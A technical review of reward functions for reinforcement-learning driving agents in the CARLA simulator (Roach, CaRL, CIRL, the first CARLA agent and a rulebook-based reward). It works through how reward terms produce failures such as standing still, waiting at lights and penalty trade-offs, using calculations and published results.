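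A penalty on sideways acceleration would more closely match what passengers experience. For a weave of a given width and speed, doubling the wavelength halves the heading penalty but cuts the peak acceleration to a quarter, so an acceleration penalty would favour gradual movements over abrupt ones much more strongly. It could be part of the true reward, with a weight based on how much discomfort people accept for a faster or safer drive. It would not keep the car in its lane by itself, and Toromanoff and colleagues did not test one, so it is unclear whether their agent would have learned as well from it.

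## An agent that stood still because it was already well placed

Other teams training agents in CARLA adopted the combination of speed, position and heading terms that Toromanoff and colleagues had introduced. One popular result is Roach, from *End-to-End Urban Driving by Imitating a Reinforcement Learning Coach* (Zhang, Liniger and colleagues, 2021). Roach learns to drive so that camera-based agents can learn by copying it. In 2025 a group at the University of Tübingen trained agents with Roach's reward, using more data for each network update. On many routes the car stood still, because being in the middle of the lane and pointing the right way already satisfied most of the reward's terms.

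### Roach's reward

Roach has no camera. Ten times a second it receives a map-like image of its surroundings from above, drawn from the simulator's own data, and chooses how to steer and how hard to accelerate or brake. Its reward at each step is the sum of five terms:

- r_speed = 1 − |s − s\*|/6, where s is the car's speed and s\* the desired speed, both in metres per second.
- r_position = −0.5 · Δp, where Δp is the distance in metres from the centre line of the planned route.
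- r_rotation = −Δr, where Δr is the angle to that line in radians.
- r_action = −0.1 if the steering has changed by more than 0.01 since the previous step (full lock is 1), and otherwise 0.
- r_terminal, which applies only to the last step of a drive. It is −1 if the car strays more than 3.5 metres from the centre line or stands still for more than 90 seconds, and −1 − s if it collides or runs a red light or stop sign.

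This reward penalises being a metre off-centre twice as much as the reward of Toromanoff and colleagues does, and a degree of heading error about a third as much.

The desired speed has a maximum of 6 m/s (about 22 km/h) and, as in the earlier reward, falls to zero before obstacles and red lights. Zhang and colleagues used the hazard detector from CARLA's built-in rule-based driver to identify obstacles. They found the speed term very helpful in training but acknowledge that Roach inherits the detector's mistakes. On multi-lane motorways, Roach slows down for vehicles in neighbouring lanes because the detector had counted them as obstacles. It also tends to collide after right turns because the detector covers only a sector of about 40 degrees and misses vehicles and pedestrians on the right.

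In such situations, a worse action gets a higher reward than a better one. If a car in the next lane lowers the desired speed to 3 m/s, slowing down for no reason earns 1 per step, while driving on at 6 m/s earns 0.5. Zhang and colleagues suggest using a better detector, or dropping the rules and building a less artificial reward.

### What a parked car earns

The position and heading terms are at most zero, and a centred, aligned car already receives that maximum. On a free road, the speed term of a stationary car is 1 − 6/6, also zero. A well-placed parked car therefore earns exactly 0 per step as long as the steering wheel stays still. The penalty for standing still too long hardly changes this, because it comes after 900 steps and, with Roach's discount factor of 0.99, counts for about 0.0001 at the start.

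Parking is far from the best policy under this reward, because flawless driving earns 1 per step, or 100 in total if it continues indefinitely. But an agent early in training does not drive flawlessly. The table leaves out the steering term, which is the same for a parked car and a moving one.

| Behaviour on a free road | Speed | Position | Heading | Total per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parked, centred and aligned | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
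| 1 m/s, 0.3 m off-centre, 5° off | 0.17 | −0.15 | −0.09 | −0.07 |
| 3 m/s, 0.5 m off-centre, 10° off | 0.50 | −0.25 | −0.17 | 0.08 |
| 3 m/s, 1 m off-centre, 10° off | 0.50 | −0.50 | −0.17 | −0.17 |
| 6 m/s, centred and aligned | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A car that accelerates before it can steer scores even lower. Suppose it drifts steadily from the middle of the lane until the drive ends at 3.5 metres. Its mean distance from the middle is 1.75 metres, which gives a penalty of 0.875 per step. At 3 m/s the speed term adds only 0.5 per step. If the drift takes five seconds, the total reward is about −32 before discounting. Even at the full 6 m/s the total is slightly below zero, so the parked car still scores higher.

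Early attempts at driving are unattractive mainly because the agent loses points at every step it is badly placed. The collision penalty matters much less. A crash at 3 m/s loses 4 points, which a centred car regains in eight steps, less than a second of driving.

Parking is thus a local optimum, and Zhang and colleagues had encountered it. They used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which repeatedly collects a batch of driving data and adjusts the policy in small steps on that batch. In its usual form, with a normal distribution over actions, PPO was "trapped in a local minimum where staying still is the most rewarding strategy".

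They overcame this with two changes. They drew actions from a beta distribution, which has fixed upper and lower limits, as a pedal does. They also added a hint to the learning algorithm, separate from the reward, that applied to the last 100 steps before a drive ended early. If the car had stood still for too long, the hint pushed the policy towards accelerating in those situations, and if it had crashed or run a light, towards slowing down. With the beta distribution alone, some training runs still collapsed.

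### Larger batches and a driving score of 2

*CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Tübingen group, describes an attempt to train driving agents on far more data than before. This requires many simulators running in parallel and, in practice, larger mini-batches. A mini-batch is the set of samples, each one step of driving, that the algorithm averages over to calculate a single update of the network.

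The group rebuilt Roach for a newer and harder version of CARLA's tests, with 36 routes of one to two kilometres. Each route has 5 to 21 staged dangerous situations, and other traffic drives at up to 80 km/h. The main measure is CARLA's driving score, which is the percentage of the route driven, reduced for each infraction. Roach had scored about 85 on the routes Zhang and colleagues used, which had no staged dangers. On the new routes it scored 22 with its original training settings and 34 with settings borrowed from research on Atari games.

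Jaeger and colleagues then raised the mini-batch from 256 to 1,024 samples, and the score fell from 34 to 2. They report that on many routes the agent was stuck in the local optimum of not driving, where it received good position and heading rewards but a poor speed reward. By the end of training it had begun to accelerate but had not yet learned to steer.

They hypothesise that larger mini-batches smooth the optimisation and so make it more prone to local optima. An update calculated from a few samples is partly random. Some updates therefore point in a direction that looks bad on average, and a few of these may move the policy through the poor driving that lies between parking and good driving. If the samples were independent, using four times as many would halve the random part. The policy would then follow the average direction more closely, and when the policy is close to parking, that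 direction leads back to parking.

The experiment does not isolate this effect. To enlarge the mini-batches, the researchers collected four times as much driving before each round of updates but kept the number of updates per round the same. If both runs used 10 million samples, as other runs of this size in the paper did, the agent with small mini-batches received about 156,000 updates and the agent with large ones about 39,000. The latter had only just learned to use the accelerator when training stopped, so it may have been learning slowly as well as stuck. Longer training with the large mini-batches would have helped distinguish the two.

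The Atari settings also left out the hint that Zhang and colleagues had added to discourage standing still. That hint might have prevented the failure with mini-batches of 1,024 samples. The agent can fail with small mini-batches too. When Jaeger and colleagues kept Roach's original settings, with mini-batches of 256, but used the higher Atari learning rate, the score also fell to 2. Zhang and colleagues' first agents, also trained with small mini-batches, had stood still as well. These results suggest that Roach's reward can leave an agent stuck early in training, and that several ordinary choices about the learning algorithm determine whether it gets out.

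### Waiting at a green light for the next red

Agents trained on Roach's reward sometimes learned to stand still for another reason. After about 2 million samples, one kept waiting at a traffic light that had turned green. This failure comes from the speed term rather than lane centring, since a centred car gets no position penalty whether it waits or drives on. At a red light, the desired speed is zero, so a stationary car receives the full speed reward of 1 at every step, with no risk of a collision.

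Jaeger and colleagues explain that lights in CARLA are often red for a long time and green only briefly. If a light were red for 30 seconds and green for 10, for example, a car that never left it would earn 1 per step during red and 0 during green, an average of 0.75. Perfect driving would earn more than that, but an inexperienced agent that averages 0.5 on the open road would earn more by staying at the light.

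Discounting makes the choice between stopping and driving on depend on when the car reaches the light. At the start of a green phase, waiting for the next red and staying there has a return of about 35, compared with 100 for perfect driving. With two seconds of green left, the return from waiting is about 79. The reward therefore creates a strong incentive to stop when the car reaches the light late in the green phase, and some incentive to arrive late if the car can influence its arrival time.

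Many of the agents eventually learned not to wait at green lights but still approached them more slowly than usual. One fully trained agent slowed from 4 to 3 m/s before a green light and accelerated to 5 m/s after passing it. Jaeger and colleagues presume that it was trying to arrive when the light next turned red. Caution is another possible explanation, because the penalty for running a red light grows with speed and a green light may change at any moment. Recordings of how the agent approaches lights that have just turned green could help distinguish the two explanations.

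Roach's reward also ties the car to a lane that a route planner has chosen in advance. The position term measures the car's distance from that lane's centre line, and the drive ends if the car gets 3.5 metres away from it. The agent therefore can't choose its lane to suit the traffic and has to change lanes where the planner says. If another vehicle is coming up in the target lane, the car has to stop and let it pass, even on a motorway. Jaeger and colleagues found that Roach often failed to stop and collided.

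### Paying for progress

For their own agent, also called CaRL, Jaeger and colleagues replaced the sum of terms with a product:

r = RC · p₁ · p₂ · … − T

RC is the percentage of the route that the car completes in this time step, so a whole route is worth 100. Each p is a factor between 0 and 1 that lowers the reward while the car breaks a rule it may sometimes have to break. A serious infraction ends the drive, and the car loses whatever progress it could still have made. The serious infractions are collisions, leaving the road, running a red light or stop sign, straying more than 30 metres from the route, and standing still for more than 90 seconds. T is an extra penalty of 1 for collisions and running red lights, and 0 otherwise.

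The paper's appendix gives the factors used in CARLA:

- Lane centring: 1 on the centre line of the nearest lane, falling in a straight line to 0 on the lane marking. It does not apply at intersections.
- Opposing lane or pavement: 0.
- Speeding: falls from 1 to 0 as the car goes from 0 to 8 km/h over the limit.
- Near-collision: 0.5 if a one-second forecast shows the car overlapping another road user. It stays in force for 500 steps, or 50 seconds.
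- Comfort: falls towards 0.5 as the car exceeds more of six limits on acceleration, jerk and turning. It also lasts for 500 steps.

A parked car earns zero reward here, as it does on a free road under Roach's reward, but the two rewards differ in what a clumsy driver earns. The figures below are for a 1 km route with lanes 3.5 metres wide and a car that is parallel to its lane and breaks no other rule. Only the signs of the figures can be compared between the two rewards, because their scales are different.

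| Behaviour on a free road | Roach's reward per step | CaRL's reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Parked in the middle | 0 | 0 |
| 3 m/s in the middle | 0.5 | 0.030 |
| 3 m/s, 1 m off-centre | 0 | 0.013 |
| 3 m/s, 1.5 m off-centre | −0.25 | 0.004 |
| 6 m/s in the middle | 1 | 0.060 |

Bad driving in the right lane earns less than good driving but always more than parking. Only the penalty T can make the return negative, and Jaeger and colleagues kept it small so that it would not discourage an agent early in training from starting to drive. On a 1 km route, T equals the reward for ten metres of progress, so a car that drives eleven metres along the middle of its lane and then crashes still earns more, before discounting, than one that never moved.

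Fixing the total at 100 also stops the agent from gaining extra reward by waiting at traffic lights. The reward itself doesn't favour an early arrival, so only the discount factor gives the agent a reason to hurry.

Most of Jaeger and colleagues' reward specifies what to do and not how to do it, as they say, but the lane-centring factor is an exception. They kept it because an agent trained without it learned to drive but ignored the lanes and used the whole road surface, which looked unnatural. The factor has much the same form as the rally car's reward, where distance from the middle also reduced the value of forward speed. It should create the same preference for the middle, but a weaker one, because here the reward reaches zero only at the lane marking and never turns negative. On a city street this preference is mostly harmless.

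When the group moved the agent to nuPlan, a simulator based on recordings of real traffic, they removed the penalty for driving within half a metre of the lane centre, because cars parked along the road had made the exact middle a poor place to drive.

The factor for the opposing lane is stricter and removes all reward for progress made there. The car keeps the reward it has already received, and the drive continues.

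### The scores in both directions

At the usual mini-batch size, the simpler reward performed worse. These driving scores are averages over five training runs, and ± shows the standard deviation between runs.

| Reward | Mini-batch of 256 | Mini-batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach | 34 ± 7 | 2 ± 2 |
| CaRL | 21 ± 11 | 38 ± 3 |

The drop from 34 to 2 is far too large to be chance, and the rise from 21 to 38 is probably real. The difference between the two rewards' best results, 38 and 34, is less certain because the four-point gap is only slightly larger than its standard error of about 3.4. At this scale, the case for CaRL's reward therefore depends on how it responds to larger mini-batches. The result at 256 samples also supports the original decision to add shaping terms, since frequent feedback on speed, position and heading helped the agent learn when each update used little data.

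The smaller number of updates alone is unlikely to explain Roach's collapse, since CaRL improved under the same change of settings. Fewer updates could still have hurt Roach more, if an agent trained with Roach's reward takes longer to learn to leave the parked position.

Jaeger and colleagues trained on 300 million samples in a week, using mini-batches of 16,384 samples on a single server with eight graphics cards. The resulting agent averaged 64 over three runs, while a version trained on 10 million samples had scored 31. That score was lower than the 38 in the table because the group had widened the agent's view of the road and stopped showing it the planned lane between intersections. These changes made the task harder to learn but let the agent see fast traffic in time.

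CaRL's score of 64 is often compared with Roach's 22, including in the paper itself. The gap reflects much more than the reward, because CaRL also had 30 times as much data, a wider view and better training settings. Roach's reward might have done better with some of these, although its collapse at 1,024 samples gave the researchers little reason to spend a week testing this. A rule-based driver with extra information about the staged dangers scored higher than CaRL, at 73.

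### Standing still under other rewards

A further experiment suggests that the trap can also arise without a reward for lane centring. To raise their score on nuPlan, Jaeger and colleagues trained an agent on a weighted sum of progress, time to collision, speed-limit compliance and comfort, in the ratio 5:5:4:2. A car that stands still on an empty road fully satisfies the last three, which carry 69 per cent of the weight. In nuPlan the agent drove anyway, and its score rose by about 2.5 points, partly because it had twice as much training data. Each nuPlan drive starts at the recorded human driver's speed, so the car can't avoid driving, and replayed traffic may run into it if it stops. In preliminary experiments in CARLA, the same kind of reward produced worse agents, which the researchers attributed to the local optimum of not driving.

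Standing still can also be the true optimum. Jaeger and colleagues cite a reward by Lu and colleagues that penalised only collisions and leaving the road, and gave nothing for progress. Under that reward, no policy scores higher than staying parked when other traffic reacts to the car. The agent still learned to drive because it also trained by imitating people and because it practised in replayed traffic, where other cars crash into one that stands still.

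*MILER* (2026), which describes an agent for driving on unstructured terrain, builds on CaRL's training code but starts with weaker penalties for collisions, unsafe speed and rough driving. The penalties rise to full strength over the first 2 per cent of training, so that the agent does not settle on staying still as the apparently safest policy. This resembles the growing collision penalty that Knox and colleagues had proposed.

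*PlanRL* (2026), a paper from another group, reports that the finished CaRL agent had a lower driving score and success rate than the paper's own method on two older CARLA benchmarks. The researchers caution that the comparison may not be fully fair, because CaRL had trained with a different vehicle model and another version of the simulator. They compared trained agents and did not vary the mini-batch size. No other group appears to have repeated the mini-batch experiment, so the evidence for the effect of batch size comes from one team, one simulator and two mini-batch sizes.

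## Two ways to penalise the opposing lane, and what each teaches

CaRL's reward gives no points for progress in the opposing lane, whereas two earlier rewards for CARLA agents subtracted points. Delavari and colleagues describe such penalties as discouraging a car from entering the lanes of oncoming traffic or remaining in them, but penalising entry is different from penalising time spent there. The reward for the first CARLA agent, from 2017, subtracted points when the car entered the opposing lane and returned them when it left. The reward for CIRL, a 2018 agent, subtracted points for every tenth of a second the car spent there. Under CIRL's reward, waiting behind a parked car forever can score higher than driving around it.

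### The first CARLA agent

*CARLA* (Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues, 2017) presented the simulator and three driving systems. One combined image recognition with hand-written driving rules, one imitated about 14 hours of recorded driving, and one was trained by reinforcement learning. The third received the two latest camera images, each 84 by 84 pixels, along with its speed, its distance to the goal, the damage so far and an instruction such as "turn left at the next intersection". It trained with A3C, the algorithm used for the rally car, for 10 million steps, or about 12 days of driving.

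Its reward at each step was

r = −1000·Δd + 0.05·Δv − 0.00002·Δc − 2·Δs − 2·Δo

where Δ means the change since the previous step, and

- d is the remaining distance to the goal in kilometres, so each metre of progress earns 1 point;
- v is the speed in km/h;
- c is the accumulated damage from collisions;
- s is the share of the car's footprint on the pavement, from 0 to 1;
- o is the share of its footprint in the opposing lane, also from 0 to 1.

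A car that moves entirely into the opposing lane loses 2 points, the same amount it earns for two metres of progress. At 20 km/h, it earns that back in less than half a second.

### A penalty that comes back

The opposing-lane term depends on the change in overlap, so it is negative only while the car is moving further into the opposing lane. If the car crosses the line in four steps, with its overlap rising by a quarter each time, it loses 0.5 points per step. While it stays fully in the opposing lane, the overlap doesn't change and the term is zero. If it then returns in four equal steps, it gains 0.5 points per step. Without discounting, the total is zero whether the car stayed for one second or one minute.

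Neither this derivation nor the calculations in the next two parts come from the papers, except where a source is named. They show that the term is very close to potential-based shaping, with the potential Φ = −2o. For a step in which the overlap goes from o to o′, the exact potential-based term would be 2o − 2γo′. The published term is 2o − 2o′. The difference is

(2o − 2o′) − (2o − 2γo′) = −2(1 − γ)o′.

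The published term therefore equals a potential-based term plus a small penalty at each step. The paper does not state the discount factor, but its first author told Knox and colleagues that it was probably 0.99. If so, the penalty for full overlap is 0.02 points per step, or 0.2 points per second. A car driving at 20 km/h earns about 0.56 points per step for progress, so the penalty for staying fully in the opposing lane is less than 4 per cent of that reward.

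The car did not get its 2 points back if a training drive ended while it was in the opposing lane. Drives ended when the car reached the goal, hit something or ran out of time. The term therefore adds 2 points to the penalty for a head-on collision, which is very little, given that such collisions are what make driving on the wrong side dangerous.

The refund does have the advantage of rewarding a car that has strayed for coming back. The car can't collect points by crossing the line repeatedly, because the penalty for each crossing is at least as large as the refund for returning. The bicycle agent rode in circles because its reward had no such safeguard.

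### CIRL's reward

Liang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *CIRL*, used the same simulator and the same two towns. They dropped the reward for progress because the waypoints for measuring it were too far apart to give useful feedback. In its place they rewarded speed at every step, and they replaced the changes in overlap with fixed penalties. The reward is an unweighted sum of five terms, some of which depend on the navigation instruction:

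- Speed v, in km/h: min(25, v) when following a lane and min(35, v) when going straight on at an intersection. In a turn the term is v up to 20 km/h and 40 − v above that.
- Steering: −15 for steering in the opposite direction to an instructed turn, and −20 for steering by more than 0.2 (full lock is 1) when the instruction is to go straight on.
- Collision: −100 for hitting a vehicle or pedestrian, and −50 for anything else.
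- Pavement: −100 at each step of overlap.
- Opposing lane: −100 at each step of overlap.

The published formula doesn't scale the overlap penalties with the amount of overlap, so a car with one wheel over the line is penalised as much as one entirely on the wrong side.

The two rewards use different scales, but both can be converted into metres of driving. Under CIRL's reward, a car below the speed cap earns 36 points per metre at any speed, because a slower car earns less per step but takes more steps to cover each metre. A single step in the opposing lane therefore cancels the reward for 2.8 metres of driving, which is more than the first CARLA agent lost for entering the lane.

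| Time spent entirely in the opposing lane | First CARLA agent, no discounting | First CARLA agent, γ = 0.99 | CIRL, no discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 0 m | 0.2 m | 28 m |
| 3 seconds | 0 m | 0.5 m | 83 m |
| 10 seconds | 0 m | 1.3 m | 278 m |
| 1 minute | 0 m | 2.0 m | 1,667 m |

### Passing a parked car

Suppose a parked car blocks the lane, the road ahead is clear, and the destination is 500 metres away. A car passing it at 60 km/h spends three seconds, or 30 steps, in the opposing lane. Knox and colleagues assume that CIRL's speed reward at this speed is 60 points per step. Each step in the opposing lane is therefore worth 60 − 100 = −40 points, and each step after the pass is worth 60.

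Liang and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.9, which makes the agent look about ten steps ahead, or one second. Discounted to the start of the manoeuvre, the pass itself is worth

−40 · (1 − 0.9³⁰)/(1 − 0.9) ≈ −383.

Driving on after the pass adds only about 25 to the return, because a reward three seconds away is discounted to 4 per cent of its value. Passing therefore has a return of about −358, while a car that waits behind the parked car receives 0 at every step. With a speed reward of 60, passing would have a higher return than waiting only if the car were back in its lane within 0.8 seconds.

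Without discounting, the ranking reverses. The pass loses 1,200 points and the remaining 27 seconds add 16,200, so passing comes out 15,000 points ahead. The problem therefore comes from combining a large penalty with a very short horizon.

The assumed speed reward of 60 is generous, since the published formula gives at most 25 to a car following its lane. The table below shows results for both values and applies the first CARLA agent's reward to the same manoeuvre. Waiting earns 0 in every case, ignoring braking and accelerating. The two agents' rewards can be compared only by sign.

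| Return from passing | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | No discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| First CARLA agent's reward | 15 | 158 | 500 |
| CIRL, speed reward of 60 | −358 | 3,103 | 15,000 |
| CIRL, speed reward capped at 25 | −708 | −226 | 4,500 |

With the cap, waiting earns a higher return than driving past, even at a discount factor of 0.99. Driving past more slowly doesn't help, because the car then spends longer in the opposing lane.

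The opposing-lane penalty changes the optimal policy here, since without it passing would be optimal at any discount factor. This result comes from calculation and has not been observed. Liang and colleagues first trained CIRL's policy to imitate 14 hours of driving, then adjusted it with 300,000 steps of reinforcement learning at a low learning rate. Their benchmark had moving traffic but no task built around a blocked lane, so the agent may never have encountered this situation. Later researchers did test agents on blocked lanes.

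### Are both terms unsafe shaping?

Knox and colleagues classify both opposing-lane terms as reward shaping that the designers never showed to be safe. That is a fair judgement of how the designers presented their rewards, but if it is applied to the terms themselves, it fits CIRL's much better than the first CARLA agent's.

Knox and colleagues calculate returns without discounting, which they consider the correct way to specify a task that ends. Without discounting, the first CARLA agent's term is potential-based except in drives that end in the opposing lane. If the car started in its own lane, the term shifts the return of those drives by at most 2 points, which is unlikely to make a bad policy optimal on a route of several hundred metres. With discounting, the small continuing penalty favours the correct side of the road, as the designers wanted.

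This term does too little to discourage driving in the opposing lane. A car that drives a whole kilometre on the wrong side and then moves back has the same undiscounted return as one that never left its lane, provided neither hits anything. Keeping to the correct side is a legal duty, so Knox and colleagues would call this a missing attribute.

CIRL's term has the opposite problem, which the undiscounted calculation preferred by Knox and colleagues would miss in the parked-car example. Without discounting, passing scores far higher than waiting, as it should. Waiting scores higher only with the discount factor used in training. Knox and colleagues treat discounting as an aid to the learning algorithm and not as part of the task, which is reasonable when judging whether a reward describes the task well. To predict what an agent will learn from the reward, a designer also has to calculate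 the return with the training discount factor.

### How the agents drove

The next table shows the percentage of test drives that reached the goal in time, with the training town before the slash and a town not used in training after it. The time limit was the time needed to drive the best route at an average of 10 km/h. The figures for imitation and the first reinforcement learning agent come from Dosovitskiy and colleagues, and those for CIRL from Liang and colleagues.

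| Task | Imitation | First CARLA agent | CIRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 95 / 97 | 89 / 74 | 98 / 100 |
| One turn | 89 / 59 | 34 / 12 | 97 / 71 |
| Full route, empty streets | 86 / 40 | 14 / 3 | 93 / 53 |
| Full route with traffic | 83 / 38 | 7 / 2 | 82 / 41 |

On the hardest task, Dosovitskiy and colleagues also measured the average distance between infractions. They counted an opposing-lane or pavement infraction when more than 30 per cent of the car's footprint was over the line, and counted it again every two seconds that the car stayed there. These are the distances in the training town, in kilometres.

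| Infraction | Hand-written rules | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposing lane | 10.2 | 33.4 | 0.18 |
| Pavement | 18.3 | 12.9 | 0.75 |
| Hitting a static object | 10.0 | 5.38 | 0.42 |
| Hitting a car | 16.4 | 3.26 | 0.58 |
| Hitting a pedestrian | 18.9 | 6.35 | 17.8 |

The reinforcement learning agent strayed into the opposing lane every 180 metres, about 185 times as often as the imitation agent, which was trained without a reward. Several things suggest that this was mainly because the reinforcement learning agent had not learned to drive, rather than because of the refund.

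The policy failed at nearly every task, including those where the opposing lane hardly matters. Reaching the goal was worth hundreds of points, but the policy rarely reached it on routes with a turn. A policy that had learned to exploit this reward's weakness would still have reached the goal, though perhaps by driving in the opposing lane.

The infractions also look more like poor steering than a settled habit. If the car averaged 20 km/h, it took 32 seconds to drive 180 metres, and one counted infraction covers at most two seconds. The car would then have spent no more than about 6 per cent of its time well over the line. Dosovitskiy and colleagues don't report its average speed, and at a higher speed the share could be larger.

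The pavement term had the same form and weight as the opposing-lane term, yet the agent mounted the pavement only a quarter as often, so the formula alone can't explain the difference. In weather the agent had not seen in training, the distance between opposing-lane infractions fell to 90 metres. Both tests used the same trained policy, so unless the drop was chance, unfamiliar images must account for much of it.

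Dosovitskiy and colleagues give several reasons for the poor results. Reinforcement learning is sensitive to its settings, and a realistic simulator is too slow for an extensive search for good ones. Urban driving is harder than the games and mazes on which the method had succeeded, and the agent trained without the techniques that helped the imitation agent cope with new images. To check that 10 million steps could be enough, they trained a copy of the agent in a 3D maze, where it scored 65 out of 100, compared with 60 for an earlier agent after 50 million steps. This makes a basic fault in the algorithm unlikely, although the maze had no lanes or oncoming traffic.

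A later experiment supports the idea that learning from images was the bottleneck. Toromanoff and colleagues trained three networks from images by reinforcement learning alone, with their own reward for speed, position and heading. One used 84-by-84-pixel images, like the first CARLA agent. All three crossed fewer than 10 per cent of the test intersections, although the reward gave frequent feedback about lane position. The researchers stopped training them after 10 million steps because they were clearly doing worse than agents with a pretrained encoder. In a newer version of CARLA, the team's finished agent completed every drive on the four original tasks in the training town. It had both a pretrained encoder and a different reward, so its success doesn't show how much the old reward held the first agent back.

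The weak penalty may still have contributed. An agent learning to steer gets little information from a running penalty of 0.02 points when progress earns 0.56, much as the weaving agent got little from small differences in lane position. Retraining the 2017 agent with a penalty for every step of overlap would show how much this mattered, but the paper doesn't report that experiment.

CIRL's results don't settle the matter either. Its reward penalised the opposing lane heavily and its success rates were far higher, but so were the imitation agent's. Toromanoff and colleagues point out that the paper leaves unclear how much the reinforcement learning added. The imitation figures in the table suggest a clear gain over imitation alone on turns, and little or none in traffic. Liang and colleagues show selected scenes in which the imitation agent drives into the opposing lane and CIRL doesn't,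 but they give no infraction rates.

The CIRL paper reports results for versions trained with parts of the reward removed or rescaled. On the one-turn task in the new town, the full reward led to 71 per cent success. Success fell to 31 per cent without the penalties for leaving the road and colliding, and to 20 per cent without the speed reward, both well below the 59 per cent reported for imitation alone. The penalties evidently helped as a group, though this test doesn't isolate the opposing-lane term. Without the speed reward, all the remaining terms are zero or negative, so a parked car gets the best possible return. That would explain the low success rate, but the paper doesn't report whether the car actually stood still.

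Dividing all the rewards by ten also lowered success, to 52 per cent. Rescaling a reward does not change how policies rank, so this drop came from the training process or from chance. Training alone can therefore considerably change how an agent drives, even one that starts from a competent policy.

### Crashing halfway or staying parked

Both rewards fail a simpler test. Knox and colleagues compare a car that drives well until it crashes halfway with one that never leaves its parking space. They presume that anyone with an interest in the outcome would prefer the parked car. For a one-kilometre route at 60 km/h, without discounting, they calculate the following returns.

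| Drive | First CARLA agent's reward | CIRL's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Parked throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Crash halfway | 501 | 16,900 |
| Arrival | 1,003 | 36,000 |

Under the first CARLA agent's reward, the crashed car earns 500 points for progress and 3 for reaching 60 km/h, and loses 2 for ending up in the opposing lane. Knox and colleagues assume that the damage measure cannot exceed 1, and its weight is 0.00002, so the collision penalty is almost zero. But Dosovitskiy and colleagues describe the penalty for hitting a pedestrian as large and suggest that it explains why their agent so rarely hit one. The damage figures may therefore have been much higher than 1. If the simulator measured impact as a change in momentum, in kg·m/s, a 1.5-tonne car stopped dead from 60 km/h would have lost 0.5 points. The damage would have to exceed 25 million for the crash to score lower than staying parked.

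Under CIRL's reward, the crashed car has earned 18,000 points for speed and lost 100 for the collision and 1,000 for an assumed second in the opposing lane. This calculation again uses the uncapped speed reward, but the result also holds with the cap for a car driving at 25 km/h, which earns the same 18,000 points over a longer time.

Under both rewards, a car that arrives earns about twice as much as one that crashes halfway. But a car scores higher by driving than by staying parked, even if it crashes halfway on every trip. For staying parked to score higher than crashing halfway, CIRL's collision penalty would have to rise from 100 to more than 17,000, and penalties that large can teach an inexperienced agent to stand still.

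CIRL's penalties can also make crashing better than swerving, because one second in the opposing lane is penalised ten times as heavily as hitting another car. Suppose it is too late to brake, and the car can either hit the vehicle ahead or swerve into an empty opposing lane for a second. With the training discount factor and the capped speed reward, swerving and driving on has a return of about −400, while colliding has a return of about −100 and ends the drive. The agent would get a higher return by crashing whenever the swerve took more than about 0.4 seconds. No one has reported CIRL doing this, and its imitation training may have kept it from learning to.

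## When the opposing lane is the only way past an obstacle

Under CIRL's reward, waiting behind a parked car can have a higher calculated return than driving around it. In *Informed Reinforcement Learning for Situation-Aware Traffic Rule Exceptions*, Bogdoll, Qin and colleagues (2024) trained agents on roads where an object blocks the lane. German traffic law generally forbids crossing a solid line but makes an exception for a blocked lane. Their reward lowers the penalty for leaving the lane when the car approaches an obstacle.

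### A reward with ranked rules

The reward uses three traffic rules. Avoiding collisions ranks highest, and staying in the lane and staying on the road share the rank below it. Andrea Censi and colleagues had earlier proposed a ranked list of this kind, called a rulebook, as a theoretical framework. Bogdoll and colleagues turned it into part of a reward:

r_rules = −c_col · C − ρ · c_lane · l · A − ρ · l · B

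C is 1 if the car collides during the step, A is 1 if it leaves its lane, and B is 1 if it leaves the road. Each is otherwise 0. The distance covered in the step is l, presumably in metres, and c_col and c_lane are fixed scaling factors. The coefficient ρ is normally 1 and falls to 0.1 near an obstacle, while the collision penalty keeps its full weight.

The agent also receives 60 points for reaching the end of the route in the correct lane, or 10 if it reaches the end in the wrong position across the road. It loses 1 point for each metre it drives below 10 km/h or above 50 km/h.

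The paper gives no value for c_lane. If it is 1, a pass takes 20 metres outside the lane and rewards are not discounted, passing earns 60 − 20 = 40 points with the full penalty and 58 with the reduced one. A car that stops behind the obstacle earns about 0, because the speed penalty also depends on distance and a stationary car covers none. Passing is therefore better under both versions. Waiting would score higher than passing only if c_lane were above 3 with the full penalty, or above 30 with the reduced one.

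A penalty per unit of distance has an advantage over CIRL's penalty per time step, since it penalises a slow pass no more than a fast one. But the reduction near an obstacle also applies to the road rule, so driving on the pavement there also incurs little penalty, whether or not anyone is walking on it.

### A thousand blocked lanes

The researchers built 1,000 scenarios in CARLA, each with an 80-metre route and an object somewhere in the lane, and used 800 for training. The agent saw an overhead image of the road, the obstacles and the planned path. It trained for 40,000 steps, with the first 3,000 on ordinary streets so that it could learn normal driving first.

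The two baseline agents controlled the car directly, choosing at each step from nine combinations of acceleration and turning rate. One used Rainbow, an improved form of deep Q-learning, and the other used DreamerV3, which learns a model of its environment and uses it to train the policy. Another version of the DreamerV3 agent chose only how far to the side the car should move. A planner then calculated a smooth path to that position, and a conventional controller followed it.

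| Agent | Full lane penalty | Reduced penalty near obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Direct control | Failed to learn the task | No clear improvement |
| Choice of path | Learned much better than direct control | Better still, but below 100% success |

Bogdoll and colleagues reported training curves of distance covered and a completion score, which was 1 for full success and 0.5 for passing the obstacle without returning to the correct lane. They gave no infraction rates. In most of the best agent's failures, the car returned to its lane too early.

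The reward gives little reason to return early. With c_lane at 1, moving back five metres sooner would save half a point at the reduced rate, while failing to finish would lose 60 points. The fixed choice of paths may better explain the early returns. It is also worth checking whether they happened where the penalty went back to its full rate.

### Why the baselines failed

The penalty for leaving the lane at the obstacle was probably not the main reason. Cutting the penalty to a tenth made no clear difference to the agents with direct control. With the reduced penalty, passing should have been the best policy for any plausible c_lane.

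Learning to pass an obstacle is much harder with direct control. The agent has to steer out, straighten up, steer back and straighten up again, which takes many separate decisions, while the other agent can start a complete lane change with one. Forty thousand steps is also very little practice for learning to steer from scratch, given that the first CARLA agent still drove badly after 10 million.

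The lane penalty may have done harm elsewhere on the route. It was reduced only near the obstacle, so an agent that drifted out of its lane earlier still received the full penalty. Standing still incurred no penalty, which resembles the trap in Roach's reward. The paper does not report whether the baselines stood still.

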